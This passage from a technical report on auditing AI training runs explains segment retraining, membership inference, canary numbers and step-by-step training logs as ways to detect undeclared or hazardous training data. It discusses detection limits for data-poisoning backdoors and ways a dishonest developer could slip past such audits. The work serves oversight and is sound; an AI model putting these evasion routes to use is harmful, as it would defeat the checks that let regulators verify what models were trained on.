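An auditor can look for undeclared data without having its text, because training on any document changes the model's weights. Choi and colleagues include two checks of this kind in their audit, both taken from earlier research on proving who trained a model. One measures how far the weights moved between two checkpoints. The other, segment retraining, repeats the training between those checkpoints using only the declared data and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer reported.

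### How far the weights moved

The weight change for segment i is the distance between the checkpoints before and after it:

‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ = √(sum of the squared changes in all the weights)

The auditor subtracts one checkpoint from the other, which takes little enough compute to do for every segment. A segment looks suspicious if the weights changed much more during it than during neighbouring segments. When Choi and colleagues simulated a splice of two GPT-2 runs, the weight change jumped at the join.

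The size of the weight change from honest training depends on the learning rate and the stage of training, so the auditor can only compare nearby segments. Choi and colleagues leave open how large a difference should count as suspicious. The comparison also fails if every segment contains undeclared data, because all the weight changes are then larger and none stands out. Choi and colleagues' protocol therefore retrains some randomly chosen segments as well as the suspicious ones.

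### Repeating a segment

To retrain a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁ and trains it on the declared data, in the declared order and with the declared settings. This produces a new set of weights, Ŵᵢ. The auditor then calculates how far Ŵᵢ is from the reported checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

distance = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ × (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) ]

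Suppose the reported segment moved the weights by 10 units, the retrained one moved them by 10.2, and the two end points are 0.3 apart. Dividing 0.3 by the average movement, 10.1, gives a distance of about 0.03. This division lets the auditor compare segments in which the weights moved by different amounts.

The auditor accepts the segment if the distance is below a tolerance, ε. Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if an honest repeat would give a distance below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, where δ is small.

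Retraining one segment of a Pythia run takes 1/143 of the original training compute, or 0.7%. Retraining five takes 3.5%, nearly three times as much as running the memorization tests on the whole run.

### Why honest repeats differ

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between processors and between runs.

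Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these errors for single training steps. They repeated each step ten times on small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, and recorded the largest difference in the weights. They did not divide these differences by how far the weights moved.

| Image model with 62,000 parameters, batches of 100 | Largest error in one step |
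|---|---|
| Same GPU, ordinary settings | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different GPU, ordinary settings | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Same GPU, deterministic settings | 0 |
| Different GPU, deterministic settings | about 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic settings force the software to add numbers in the same order each time. These settings removed the error on the same GPU, but on a different GPU the error was larger than with ordinary settings. Training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory, increased the error by up to a factor of 1,000. Batch size made little difference.

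An auditor can easily set the wrong tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures errors of 10⁻⁸ on one type of GPU and uses that as the tolerance. If an honest developer trained on another type, the error could be 10⁻⁶, and the auditor would reject a true report.

Errors also build up over many steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same data, random seed and software version. The weights moved further apart as training went on, though much less than when the data order changed.

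Over a whole run, the effect is large enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the pretraining of a model with 1 billion parameters, using the same starting weights, data order and type of GPU. They then gave the models identical safety training and tested them with prompts designed to get around it. The two repeats were barely more alike in which prompts worked on them than models trained with different seeds. An auditor therefore learns little by repeating a whole run and comparing the final models. Restarting from each reported checkpoint limits how far the errors can build up.

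### Setting the tolerance

The auditor can estimate normal variation by repeating an honest segment several times. If the tolerance equals the largest of four honest distances, a fifth honest repeat has a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. A false-positive rate of 5% requires 19 repeats if the auditor makes no assumption about how the distances vary. For a Pythia run, those repeats would take about 13% of the original training compute before the auditor checks any suspicious segments.

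Adding a safety margin takes less compute but makes the check less sensitive. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) set their tolerance at ten times the largest error in their own honest segments, with a minimum of 0.0001. For a small image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 between audits because some GPU operations did not repeat exactly. Even so, about 3% of honest runs of this classifier failed the check. These models had at most 500,000 parameters, so the figures do not carry over directly to language models, but they show how much a tolerance can vary even when the auditor follows the same procedure.

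### The additions that researchers tested

For the 50% addition that the memorization test missed, Choi and colleagues added web text from the declared source to the first, tenth or last segment of a GPT-2 run. Alternatively, they added 5% more text from GitHub, a site that mostly hosts computer code. They also added one thirty-second more text from the declared source to the first, middle or last segment of a run of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

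Retraining distinguished all these segments from honest ones. The researchers compared the distances with those between several honest repeats, using four random seeds for GPT-2 and five for Pythia. The weight change also spiked at the altered GPT-2 segments. For Pythia, the researchers report a suspicious spike only when the addition was in the middle of training.

| Model | Undeclared text added to one segment | Tokens | Standard documents | Multiple of the 250-document backdoor dose |
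|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50%, same source | 246 million | 146,000 | 584 |
| GPT-2 | 5%, different source | 24.6 million | 14,600 | 58 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 3.1%, same source | 65.5 million | 39,000 | 156 |

These are the smallest additions the researchers tested, so the detection limit could be much lower. Finding it would require testing smaller and smaller additions until retraining no longer distinguished them. All three additions also exceed 10,000 documents, the rough starting estimate for a whole field of knowledge, so the experiments do not show whether retraining would detect that many documents, even if they were all in one segment.

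The 5% result may also come from an easy case for the auditor, because code differs from web text more than a biology paper does and may move the weights in a more unusual direction. The Pythia experiment is less open to this concern because its extra text came from the same source as the declared data.

### A rough model of smaller additions

A simple model suggests how the signal shrinks as the amount of undeclared text gets smaller. Suppose every token pushes the weights by the same small amount in a random direction. After n tokens the weights have moved a distance proportional to √n, as in a random walk. If a developer adds a share x of undeclared text to a segment, the total movement grows by a factor of √(1 + x), which for small x is an increase of about x/2. Retraining on only the declared text leaves out the undeclared pushes, so the difference between the retrained and original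 weights shows their full effect, which is about √x of the declared movement.

| Undeclared text in one segment | Share of declared text | Increase in weight change | Retraining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 146,000 documents | 50% | 22% | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, 14,600 documents | 5% | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| Pythia, 39,000 documents | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 10,000 documents | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.09 |
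| Pythia, 250 documents | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.014 |

Under the model, retraining should be much more sensitive than the weight change. An increase of 0.4% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between neighbouring segments, whereas a distance of 0.09 would stand out if honest repeats stayed below 0.01.

One measurement by Nguyen and colleagues fits the random-walk model. In a 50-step segment of their image classifier's training, the reported end weights reflected only the first 35 steps. A random walk predicts a distance of √(15/50), or 0.55, and they measured 0.58. Movement in a straight line would have given 0.30. This is a single case in a tiny model, and it involved missing steps instead of extra ones.

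Under the model, the smallest share that retraining can detect is roughly the square of the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.05 gives a detection limit of 0.25% of a Pythia segment, or about 3,100 documents. A tolerance of 0.01 gives 0.01%, or about 125 documents, which is below the backdoor dose. Reducing the noise by a factor of five would therefore reduce the detection limit by a factor of 25.

The real limits could be higher, because successive batches push the weights partly in the same direction. The declared text then moves the weights further than a random walk would, so an addition has a smaller relative effect. The limits could also be lower, because a small disturbance can grow during the remaining steps of the segment.

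Suliman and colleagues replaced training examples with others chosen to leave the weights almost unchanged. The weights tended to differ less when the model already predicted the replaced examples well. Text that teaches a model something new should therefore also be easier to detect than predictable text.

They also found that replacing a whole batch produced a difference at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit training and about 100 times the honest error in bfloat16. Replacing only one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16 produced a difference that was similar to the honest error or about ten times as large.

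### The chance of retraining an affected segment

Retraining can detect an addition only in the segments the auditor retrains. If a run has N segments, a of them contain undeclared data, and the auditor retrains r at random, then

chance of retraining at least one affected segment = 1 − C(N − a, r) / C(N, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The table below uses a Pythia run of 143 segments.

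| Affected segments | Chance with 5 retrained | Segments to retrain for a 95% chance | Documents per affected segment, if 10,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 136 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 31% | 36 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 89% | 7 | 200 |
| 143 | 100% | 1 | 70 |

To detect hazardous documents, the auditor must retrain a segment that contains some of them, and the resulting signal must exceed the noise. If all the documents are in one segment, the signal is strongest, but five random retrainings would probably miss that segment. If the same documents are spread over the whole run, the auditor is certain to retrain an affected segment, but the signal there is much weaker.

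The overall power depends on both the chance of retraining an affected segment and the chance of detecting the addition once that segment is retrained. With one affected segment, a 3.5% chance of retraining it and an 80% chance of then detecting the addition give a power of 2.8%. With fifty affected segments and a 20% chance of detection in each, five retrainings have a power of about 30%. Averaging the distances from five segments would reduce the random error by a factor of only about 2.2, which is not enough to make up for spreading the dose over 143 segments.

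The weight change should direct the auditor to segments with large additions, so a developer who put a lot of undeclared text in one place would face much worse odds than 3.5%. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few segments would still pass the audit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of such audits in *OPEN-1B*.

Nguyen and colleagues report similar odds for their check. When they retrained ten short segments per run, the chance of selecting a single altered one was between 1.5% and 12%. They also identify two conditions for the random sample to be informative. The developer must commit to every checkpoint before learning which segments the auditor will select, and the end of each segment must match the start of the next. The auditor can check the second condition using only hashes of the checkpoints.

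### Lowering the noise

Saving checkpoints more often would improve the signal without changing the amount of retraining. If Pythia's developers had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the run would have 1,430 segments, and the auditor could retrain 50 of them with the compute needed for five long ones. The chance of finding a single batch of undeclared text would still be 3.5%, but that text would make up ten times as large a share of its segment. By the rough model, the retraining distance would be about three times as large, and errors would build up over fewer steps. To avoid storing so many checkpoints, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat only the segment the auditor has selected and save closer checkpoints, so that the auditor can check a shorter piece.

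Deterministic training could remove most of the noise, and some large developers already use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training software as deterministic from end to end. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training is becoming standard in industry, although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%.

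If retraining a segment on the declared data reproduces the reported checkpoint exactly, the auditor can set the tolerance to zero, and even one undeclared document in that segment would cause a mismatch. But the auditor needs the same hardware and software as the developer. PyTorch, a common training library, has a deterministic mode that guarantees identical results only when the release and platform are the same. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computing infrastructure that partial re-running requires "a tall order", and an auditor may not be able to get a developer's specialized hardware.

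Some researchers are trying to reproduce computations exactly across different processors, so that an auditor would not need the same machines as the developer. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary processors, if the auditor knows which GPU the developer used. It also warns that ignoring small hardware differences offers no formal guarantee, because a dishonest developer might hide harmful changes within them.

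An exact match would still tell the auditor only about the segments they retrained.

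## Testing checkpoints for particular excluded documents

An auditor who has a list of excluded documents can test checkpoints from the whole run with little compute and no retraining. The list might be the developer's own record of what its filter removed, or a set of papers that a regulator considers hazardous. For each document, the auditor checks whether the model predicts the text better than it would if it had not been trained on that document.

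Testing a checkpoint for a particular document is called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined the basic problem as deciding whether a record was in a model's training set, given the record and the ability to query the model. They tested models that sort records into categories. Language models are harder to test because they usually train on each text about once, among billions of others.

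### From a loss to a verdict

The memorization delta compares two checkpoints of the same model to account for texts that are easy to predict. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest membership tests, instead compares the model with others trained for that comparison.

The tester trains many reference models with the same design as the audited one, each on a random half of a large pool of documents. About half of the reference models have therefore trained on any given document. The tester records the document's loss in every reference model, fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest, and calculates

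score = (likelihood of the audited model's loss under the "trained" curve) / (likelihood under the "not trained" curve)

Suppose a medical abstract has an average loss of 2.60 in the reference models that trained on it and 2.70 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.13 in both groups. If its loss in the audited model is 2.58, the score is about 1.5, which is only slight evidence that the audited model trained on it.

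Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document the model did not train on. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In the invented example, if every document behaved like the abstract, the AUC would be about 0.71.

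### The strongest test at scale

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, 128 for each model size, to test how well LiRA works on language models. Each model trained once on web text, with about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest processed about 20 billion tokens.

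| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The AUC never reached 0.7 under these ordinary training conditions. The researchers had expected similar results at every model size, because the training data grew with the model, but the results were irregular and they could only suggest reasons why. An auditor therefore cannot safely extrapolate from the table to a commercial model.

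More reference models would not have helped much, since doubling their number from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The AUC did exceed 0.7 when a model trained on the same text more than once. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes over half the data gave 0.744, while one pass over all of it gave 0.620. Longer documents and those that came late in training were also easier to detect.

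Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be training data for a 140-million-parameter model, 287 had not been used to train it. Many verdicts also depended on the random seed that set the order of the training batches. An auditor would need much better evidence than this to accuse a developer of training on a particular excluded document.

Correctly detecting a document also does not show that the model learned anything from it that a user could retrieve. Hayes and colleagues tried to estimate how often the model would reproduce the 713 documents that LiRA correctly identified. For the most easily reproduced one, a user would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens.

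LiRA requires too much computing for an audit. With 128 reference models, it would take 128 times the computing of the original training, and Choi and colleagues had already rejected repeating that training even once. These results are more useful as an estimate of the best that tests requiring less computing could achieve.

### Pooling weak evidence

An auditor can test whether a developer trained on a list of documents without judging each one separately. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined the evidence from many texts in tests of Pythia models. They calculated ten measurements based on loss for each paragraph, defined as a stretch of text that fits into the model's input. A simple classifier, trained on 1,000 texts from the training data and 1,000 from outside it, turned these into one score. They then compared the scores of a whole set of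 paragraphs with those of texts known to be outside the training data.

The table gives the AUC for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the texts | One paragraph | One document | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.844 |
| Hacker News (a technology forum) | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.709 |

Pooling worked only if the test on single paragraphs was at least slightly better than guessing, with a minimum AUC of about 0.51 according to Puerto and colleagues. The pooled AUC was 0.55 for 500 general web pages, 0.551 for 500 court documents and 0.497 for 500 files of computer code. It was 0.637 for abstracts of medical papers, the closest of these sources to the text an exclusion audit would cover. The preprints were a favourable case because they averaged about 14,000 tokens, more than eight times the standard length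 of 1,680 tokens.

The same method worked much better on text from a later stage of training. After the researchers fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia with four passes over a small set of Wikipedia articles, the AUC for 500 articles was 0.997, compared with about 0.65 for the articles in its pretraining data. This helps an auditor, since undeclared text matters most near the end of training.

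### How many listed documents the test needs

The number of documents required depends mainly on how well the test separates single documents and on how much of the list the developer used. Suppose the auditor scales the scores so that documents the model did not train on average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Documents it did train on average d, the separation per document. If the developer used a fraction f of a list of n documents, the average score of the whole list rises by f × d. For an honest developer, the average of n independent scores varies with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The undeclared documents therefore shift the average by

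f × d × √n standard deviations

At a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power, the shift has to be 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard deviations. Squaring this gives about 8.6, so the list must contain at least 8.6 / (f²d²) documents. Multiplying by f gives the detection limit:

listed documents the developer used = 8.6 / (f × d²)

If both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, d can be calculated from the AUC:

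d = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share of the area equal to the AUC below it. For an AUC of 0.7, z is 0.524 and d is 0.74. The auditor would then detect 16 documents if they made up the whole list, but would need about 1,600 if they made up 1% of it.

Since f is the number of used documents divided by n, the formula can also give the limit for a list of known length:

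listed documents the developer used = 2.93 × √n / d

Making the list four times as long doubles the detection limit if the developer used none of the added documents, so an auditor should leave out documents that the developer is unlikely to have used.

| AUC for one document | d | Limit if the developer used the whole list | Limit if it used 1% of the list | Limit for a list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
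| 0.51 | 0.035 | 6,800 | 680,000 | 8,300 |
| 0.553 (the largest model above) | 0.19 | 240 | 24,000 | 1,550 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 67 | 6,700 | 820 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 16 | 1,600 | 390 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 3 | 260 | 160 |

At an AUC of 0.7, an audit could detect the 250 documents that installed a backdoor only if they made up at least about 6% of the list, so the list could have no more than 4,000 documents. At an AUC of 0.553, they would have to make up almost all of it. But a backdoor's trigger documents are unlikely to be on any list of hazardous papers.

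Training on a field of knowledge should be easier to detect. If all 10,000 documents in the rough starting estimate were on the list, then by the formula, a test with an AUC of 0.553 could detect them in a list of about 400,000. But the formula is optimistic, because its assumptions become harder to satisfy as f gets smaller.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the auditor knows exactly how an honest developer's list would score. At an AUC of 0.7, training on 1% of the listed documents raises the list's average score by only 0.0074 standard deviations. If the comparison texts are slightly easier or harder for the model than the listed ones, the auditor's estimate of the honest average could be off by 0.02 standard deviations, almost three times that increase. Lengthening the list does not reduce this error.

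It also assumes independent scores, but the scores of documents on one subject are likely to be correlated. A model that is good at virology will predict all the virology papers on the list a little better. If the scores of any two documents have a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation of the average stays above about 0.03 no matter how long the list is. The auditor could then reach an AUC of 0.7 only if the developer had trained on at least 12% of the list.

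The results on preprints suggest these problems are real. With an AUC of 0.697 for one document, 500 independent documents should give a pooled AUC of almost exactly 1. The measured value was 0.943, about what nine independent documents would give. Part of the difference may come from how the test combined paragraphs, but before relying on a limit calculated for independent documents, an auditor should check it on documents from the declared data.

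The assumption of equal spread matters less when the auditor averages scores, because the scores of unused documents determine the threshold, but it does affect the conversion from AUC to d. If training affects a few documents strongly and most hardly at all, an auditor could do better by counting extremely high scores than by averaging.

Puerto and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to answer questions, using lists of questions that were only partly in its training data. With 20 questions per list, the test still detected a list when 20% of its questions were not in the training data. When half were not, it detected the list only half the time.

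### Documents that appear more than once

*Hubble* is a good test of membership inference because texts were inserted into the training data at random, so those a model trained on do not differ systematically from the others. Wei and colleagues ran four tests that need no reference models on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. One test used the average loss, two used the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and the fourth compared the loss with how much ordinary file compression could shrink the text.

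The table gives the best AUC of the four tests, and the detection limits that the formula gives for the biographies.

| Copies of each text | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions (MMLU) | Limit if the developer used the whole list of biographies | Limit if it used 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 | 130 | 13,000 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 | 18 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 | 3 | 270 |
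| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | a few |

The limits are numbers of distinct texts, each with the stated number of copies. The last row is a judgement, because with an AUC this close to 1 an auditor would look for individual outliers instead of averaging.

The test that compares each token's probability with those of the alternatives was the most accurate when there were few copies, but at 64 copies or more it did slightly worse than the plain loss.

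These results are encouraging for single facts when the developer repeated one text. In the model trained on less text, 16 copies of a biography were enough for cued recall, and a membership test distinguishes most biographies from unseen ones at that count. But if 16 documents state the same fact in different words, each is a separate text with one copy. The auditor would need all 16 on the list and would still be far below the detection limit of 130.

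The single-copy results also suggest that the tests get no easier at larger scale. This model had eight times as many parameters as the largest one tested with LiRA and was trained on 25 times as much text. The tests' AUC of 0.55 to 0.58 is in the lower part of the earlier range. But Wei and colleagues used weaker tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Can anyone know the false-positive rate?

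Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, raise a more basic objection. An author trying to convince a judge that a company trained on their work has to show that the test result would be very unlikely if the company had not done so. That requires knowing how models trained on everything except this work would behave, and nobody outside the company can train such models.

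Testing other texts that the model did not see is not a reliable way to estimate the false-positive rate for a particular document. In one of their examples, a model that did not train on a particular document has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, while its loss on every other unseen document is 1. A tester who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training would estimate a false-positive rate of zero from the other documents, but the true rate for this document is 50%.

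The comparison texts can also differ from the suspect ones in ways unrelated to training. Many researchers used texts published after a model's training data ended, but these mention later events and may cover different topics. Choosing texts from just before and just after that date reduces the difference, but then the test gives no evidence about older documents.

Unpublished drafts of a document seem to be a better comparison, but Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a text influences what other people write. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an equally plausible name the author might have chosen, because many web articles mention him. A developer may likewise have removed a hazardous paper but kept news reports and reviews that describe it. The model would then predict the paper better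 than a comparable unpublished one, and the auditor might wrongly accuse the developer of training on it.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that tests frequently classified texts as training data when the texts only resembled something the model had trained on. The paper describes an auditor who presents such a test in court, where the accused party discredits it by showing how often it makes this error.

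Results for the Pythia models conflict, and the choice of comparison texts may be part of the reason. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that follows how the loss changes from token to token. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 23.4% of training texts in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, compared with 6.7% for the plain loss. Yet Lesci and colleagues found no lasting memorization in a model of that size. For computer code, adjusting the loss for repeated words detected 69.8% of training texts in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, whereas Puerto and colleagues did no better than chance on code even with 500 documents. Some of the apparent success may come from differences between the training and comparison texts, which would make the stated false-positive rate wrong.

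Even if the false positive rate really were 1%, the test would produce many false accusations. If a developer had used 100 documents from a list of 10,000, a test with these error rates would flag about 23 of them, along with about 99 documents the developer had not used.

### What checkpoints add

An auditor with checkpoints has an advantage over an author in court, because the memorization delta removes the effect of anything the model learned about the subject in earlier segments. News reports about a hazardous paper would mislead the auditor only if the model trained on them during the segment under test, and the auditor can look for them in that segment's declared data.

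Comparing checkpoints does not by itself establish a false-positive rate, because a training segment with many declared biology articles would raise the deltas of all the biology papers on the list.

Segment retraining can fill this gap by giving the auditor a model that has seen none of that segment's undeclared text. Zhang and colleagues say an outsider cannot make a comparison with such a model, but they accept membership tests as sound in research settings where the tester can repeat the training with and without particular data. The auditor would flag the segment if the average loss on the listed documents was lower in the reported checkpoint than in every honest repeat. As with the comparison of weights, a 5% false-positive rate would require 19 repeats of each segment the auditor tests this way.

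This use of retraining also removes the need for independent scores, because honest repeats show the auditor how much the model's overall ability in virology varies. A mismatch would show that something other than the declared data had improved the model's predictions of the listed documents. That could be undeclared text on the same subject rather than the documents themselves, but such text would also break an exclusion claim.

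An auditor who checks all 143 segments of a Pythia run for a drop in loss needs the stricter threshold for whole runs, which multiplies the detection limit by about 2.5. If the whole list fell in one segment, the auditor would need 40 documents at an AUC of 0.7 instead of 16, and 250 documents would have to make up about 16% of the list. The AUC should be higher right after the segment than at the end of training, which would offset some of this increase, but none of these studies measured by how much.

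### Texts prepared in advance

Zhang and colleagues also describe tests that need neither retraining nor comparison texts, if someone prepares the documents before the developer collects them. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, the tester calculates the model's loss on the real number and on a large random sample of alternatives. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it lands in the lowest 1% exactly 1% of the time. In general,

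false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest rank that the tester accepts as evidence.

Because the publisher draws each number separately, the ranks from different articles are also independent if the model has not trained on those articles. The pooled test then has a known distribution, so its false-positive rate no longer depends on the subject matter. The numbers must not influence other web pages, so they should be meaningless to human readers. An archive of controlled biology papers could add such numbers to the copies it distributes, and an auditor could later check whether a developer had trained on that archive.

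This would not help with papers already circulating without such numbers. The signal may also be weak, since the model would typically see each number once. Zhang and colleagues mention two other sound methods, but both need much more than a small dose. One is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which they say testers can detect when as little as 5% of the training text carries it, or 15 billion tokens in a Pythia run. The other is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. In *Hubble*, this first became detectable for Wikipedia passages at 16 copies.

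## Recording and replaying individual training steps

Hardware noise and the small number of segments an auditor can repeat both limit what segment retraining can detect. Replaying single steps could reduce both problems, because a step repeated immediately on the same machine can match the original exactly, and an auditor can spread the same amount of computing over thousands of steps. The obstacle is storage, since repeating a step requires the weights from just before it and the optimizer's state, which for the common Adam optimizer means two running averages per weight. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this comes to about 144 gigabytes per step, or about 20 petabytes for the whole run.

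Liu and Sharma avoid storing all this. Their system, Witnesses, runs a recording program beside the training software on the developer's machines. The program writes a short entry for every step and immediately repeats a few randomly chosen steps, while it can still recover the numbers it needs. The auditor later checks the entries using only one processor core and a fixed amount of memory.

### What the program records

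Each entry identifies the batch by two kinds of hash. One covers the whole batch, so changing a single token changes it. The other gives a number for every stretch of L consecutive tokens:

hash = (t₁ × a^(L−1) + t₂ × a^(L−2) + … + t_L) mod m

Here t₁ to t_L are the token numbers, a is a fixed base and m is a large prime. With a = 10, the tokens 5, 2, 7 give 527, and the next window, 2, 7, 4, gives 274. Anyone who has a text can calculate its numbers and look for them in the record. An auditor could therefore search the recorded batches for exact passages from a hazardous paper without receiving the training data.

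The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the product, called a sketch. If the sketch reduces each row of 2,048 weights to 21 numbers, any change to a row that leaves all 21 numbers the same must alter at least 22 weights, because the alterations have to cancel out in 21 separate sums. The program hashes the optimizer's state separately.

Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a key that the program replaces after one use, so editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. The auditor also checks that every step starts from the state in which the previous one ended, which would reveal extra training between two recorded steps. These checks do not rule out that a recorded step used text missing from its declared batch.

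After the program records the state before and after a step, it derives a random number from the record. If the number is below the replay rate p, the program reruns the step on the declared batch and compares the weight sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded results. The developer cannot predict which steps the program will replay.

A developer could still restart training until a dishonest run passed by luck, which would take about 12 attempts on average for a run with 250 affected steps and a 1% replay rate. The auditor therefore issues a one-time number for each run and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Hardware faults often interrupt long runs, so the auditor would also need a rule for honest restarts.

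### The chance that undeclared text escapes

If the program replays each step independently with probability p, and k steps used undeclared text, then

chance that all k escape = (1 − p)^k

For 95% power, the replay rate has to be

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is about 3/k when k is large. The table applies this to some of the doses from earlier experiments and assumes a run as long as Pythia's.

| Undeclared text | Affected steps | Power at a 1% replay rate | Replay rate for 95% power |
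|---|---|---|---|
| Four batches made up entirely of planted text | 4 | 4% | 53% |
| 10 documents in separate steps | 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 16 copies of a biography in separate steps | 16 | 15% | 17% |
| 250 backdoor documents in separate steps | 250 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 documents scattered over the run | about 9,700 | nearly 100% | 0.03% |

At a 1% replay rate, the detection limit is 299 affected steps. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the run or the number of tokens per batch, because one short undeclared document changes a step's result as surely as a whole undeclared batch does. The replay of an honest step should match its record exactly, so the auditor doesn't need a high threshold to avoid false accusations.

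Sampling single steps also helps when a developer puts all the undeclared text in one part of the run. Suppose 10,000 undeclared documents fall in one Pythia segment, affecting all of its 1,000 steps. Retraining five random segments takes 3.5% of the original compute and has a 3.5% chance of including that segment. Replaying a random 3.5% of all steps takes the same compute and would almost certainly include some of the affected steps.

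Hazardous documents are hardest to detect when they fit into a few training steps. The 250 backdoor documents would fill only a fifth of one Pythia batch. They would probably have less effect in a single batch than if they were spread out, if Souly and colleagues are right that a model needs several successive gradient steps on planted text. But their Pythia model learned to switch languages after about four batches of planted text, and an auditor who replayed 1% of steps would miss all of them 96% of the time. An auditor could require a higher replay rate near the end of training, when the model has the least time left to forget. Replaying 53% of the last 1,430 steps would add only about 0.5% to the compute for the whole run.

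### How much the proof guarantees

The formal guarantee is weaker than the formula. Liu and Sharma prove that k invalid steps pass with probability at most εᵏ, where

ε = the larger of (1 − p) and (1 − p × g/N)

N is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights that someone could alter without changing the sketch. For the invented sketch above, g is 22. With 2 billion weights and a 1% replay rate, the second term is about 10⁻¹⁰ below 1, so the proof gives practically no assurance even against 250 invalid steps.

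This worst case assumes a developer who alters the weights without changing the sketch or the optimizer's state. Ordinary training on an undeclared document also changes the optimizer's running averages, which the replay compares in full. For such training, the proof gives 1 − p for each step, and the (1 − p)^k formula holds.

The researchers also tampered with a model of 100 million parameters, trying to change its output on chosen texts without changing the sketch or the model's behaviour on ordinary training text. The sketch detected every altered model they report. The closer they kept the sketch to the original, the less they could change the output on the chosen texts without damaging the model elsewhere. These results are encouraging, but they don't close the gap in the proof. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas in practice the comparison of sketches has to allow for small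 rounding differences.

### Tests and overheads

Liu and Sharma tested detection by swapping, adding and removing training text and replaying 1% of steps. The detection rates matched their predictions almost exactly. They always spread the changes evenly over the run, so these tests do not cover undeclared text concentrated in a few steps.

The system's overhead was measured on models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. With the system, training the largest model, split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Replaying 1% of steps accounts for about one percentage point of the extra time. Most of the rest comes from copying the optimizer's state off the GPUs and writing the record.

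The program could save the state less often and, when it selects a step for replay, retrain from the last saved state. If r is the share of steps at which it saves the state, γ the cost of saving and e the cost of repeating a step, the average extra cost per step is

γ × r + ½ × e × p × (1/r − 1)

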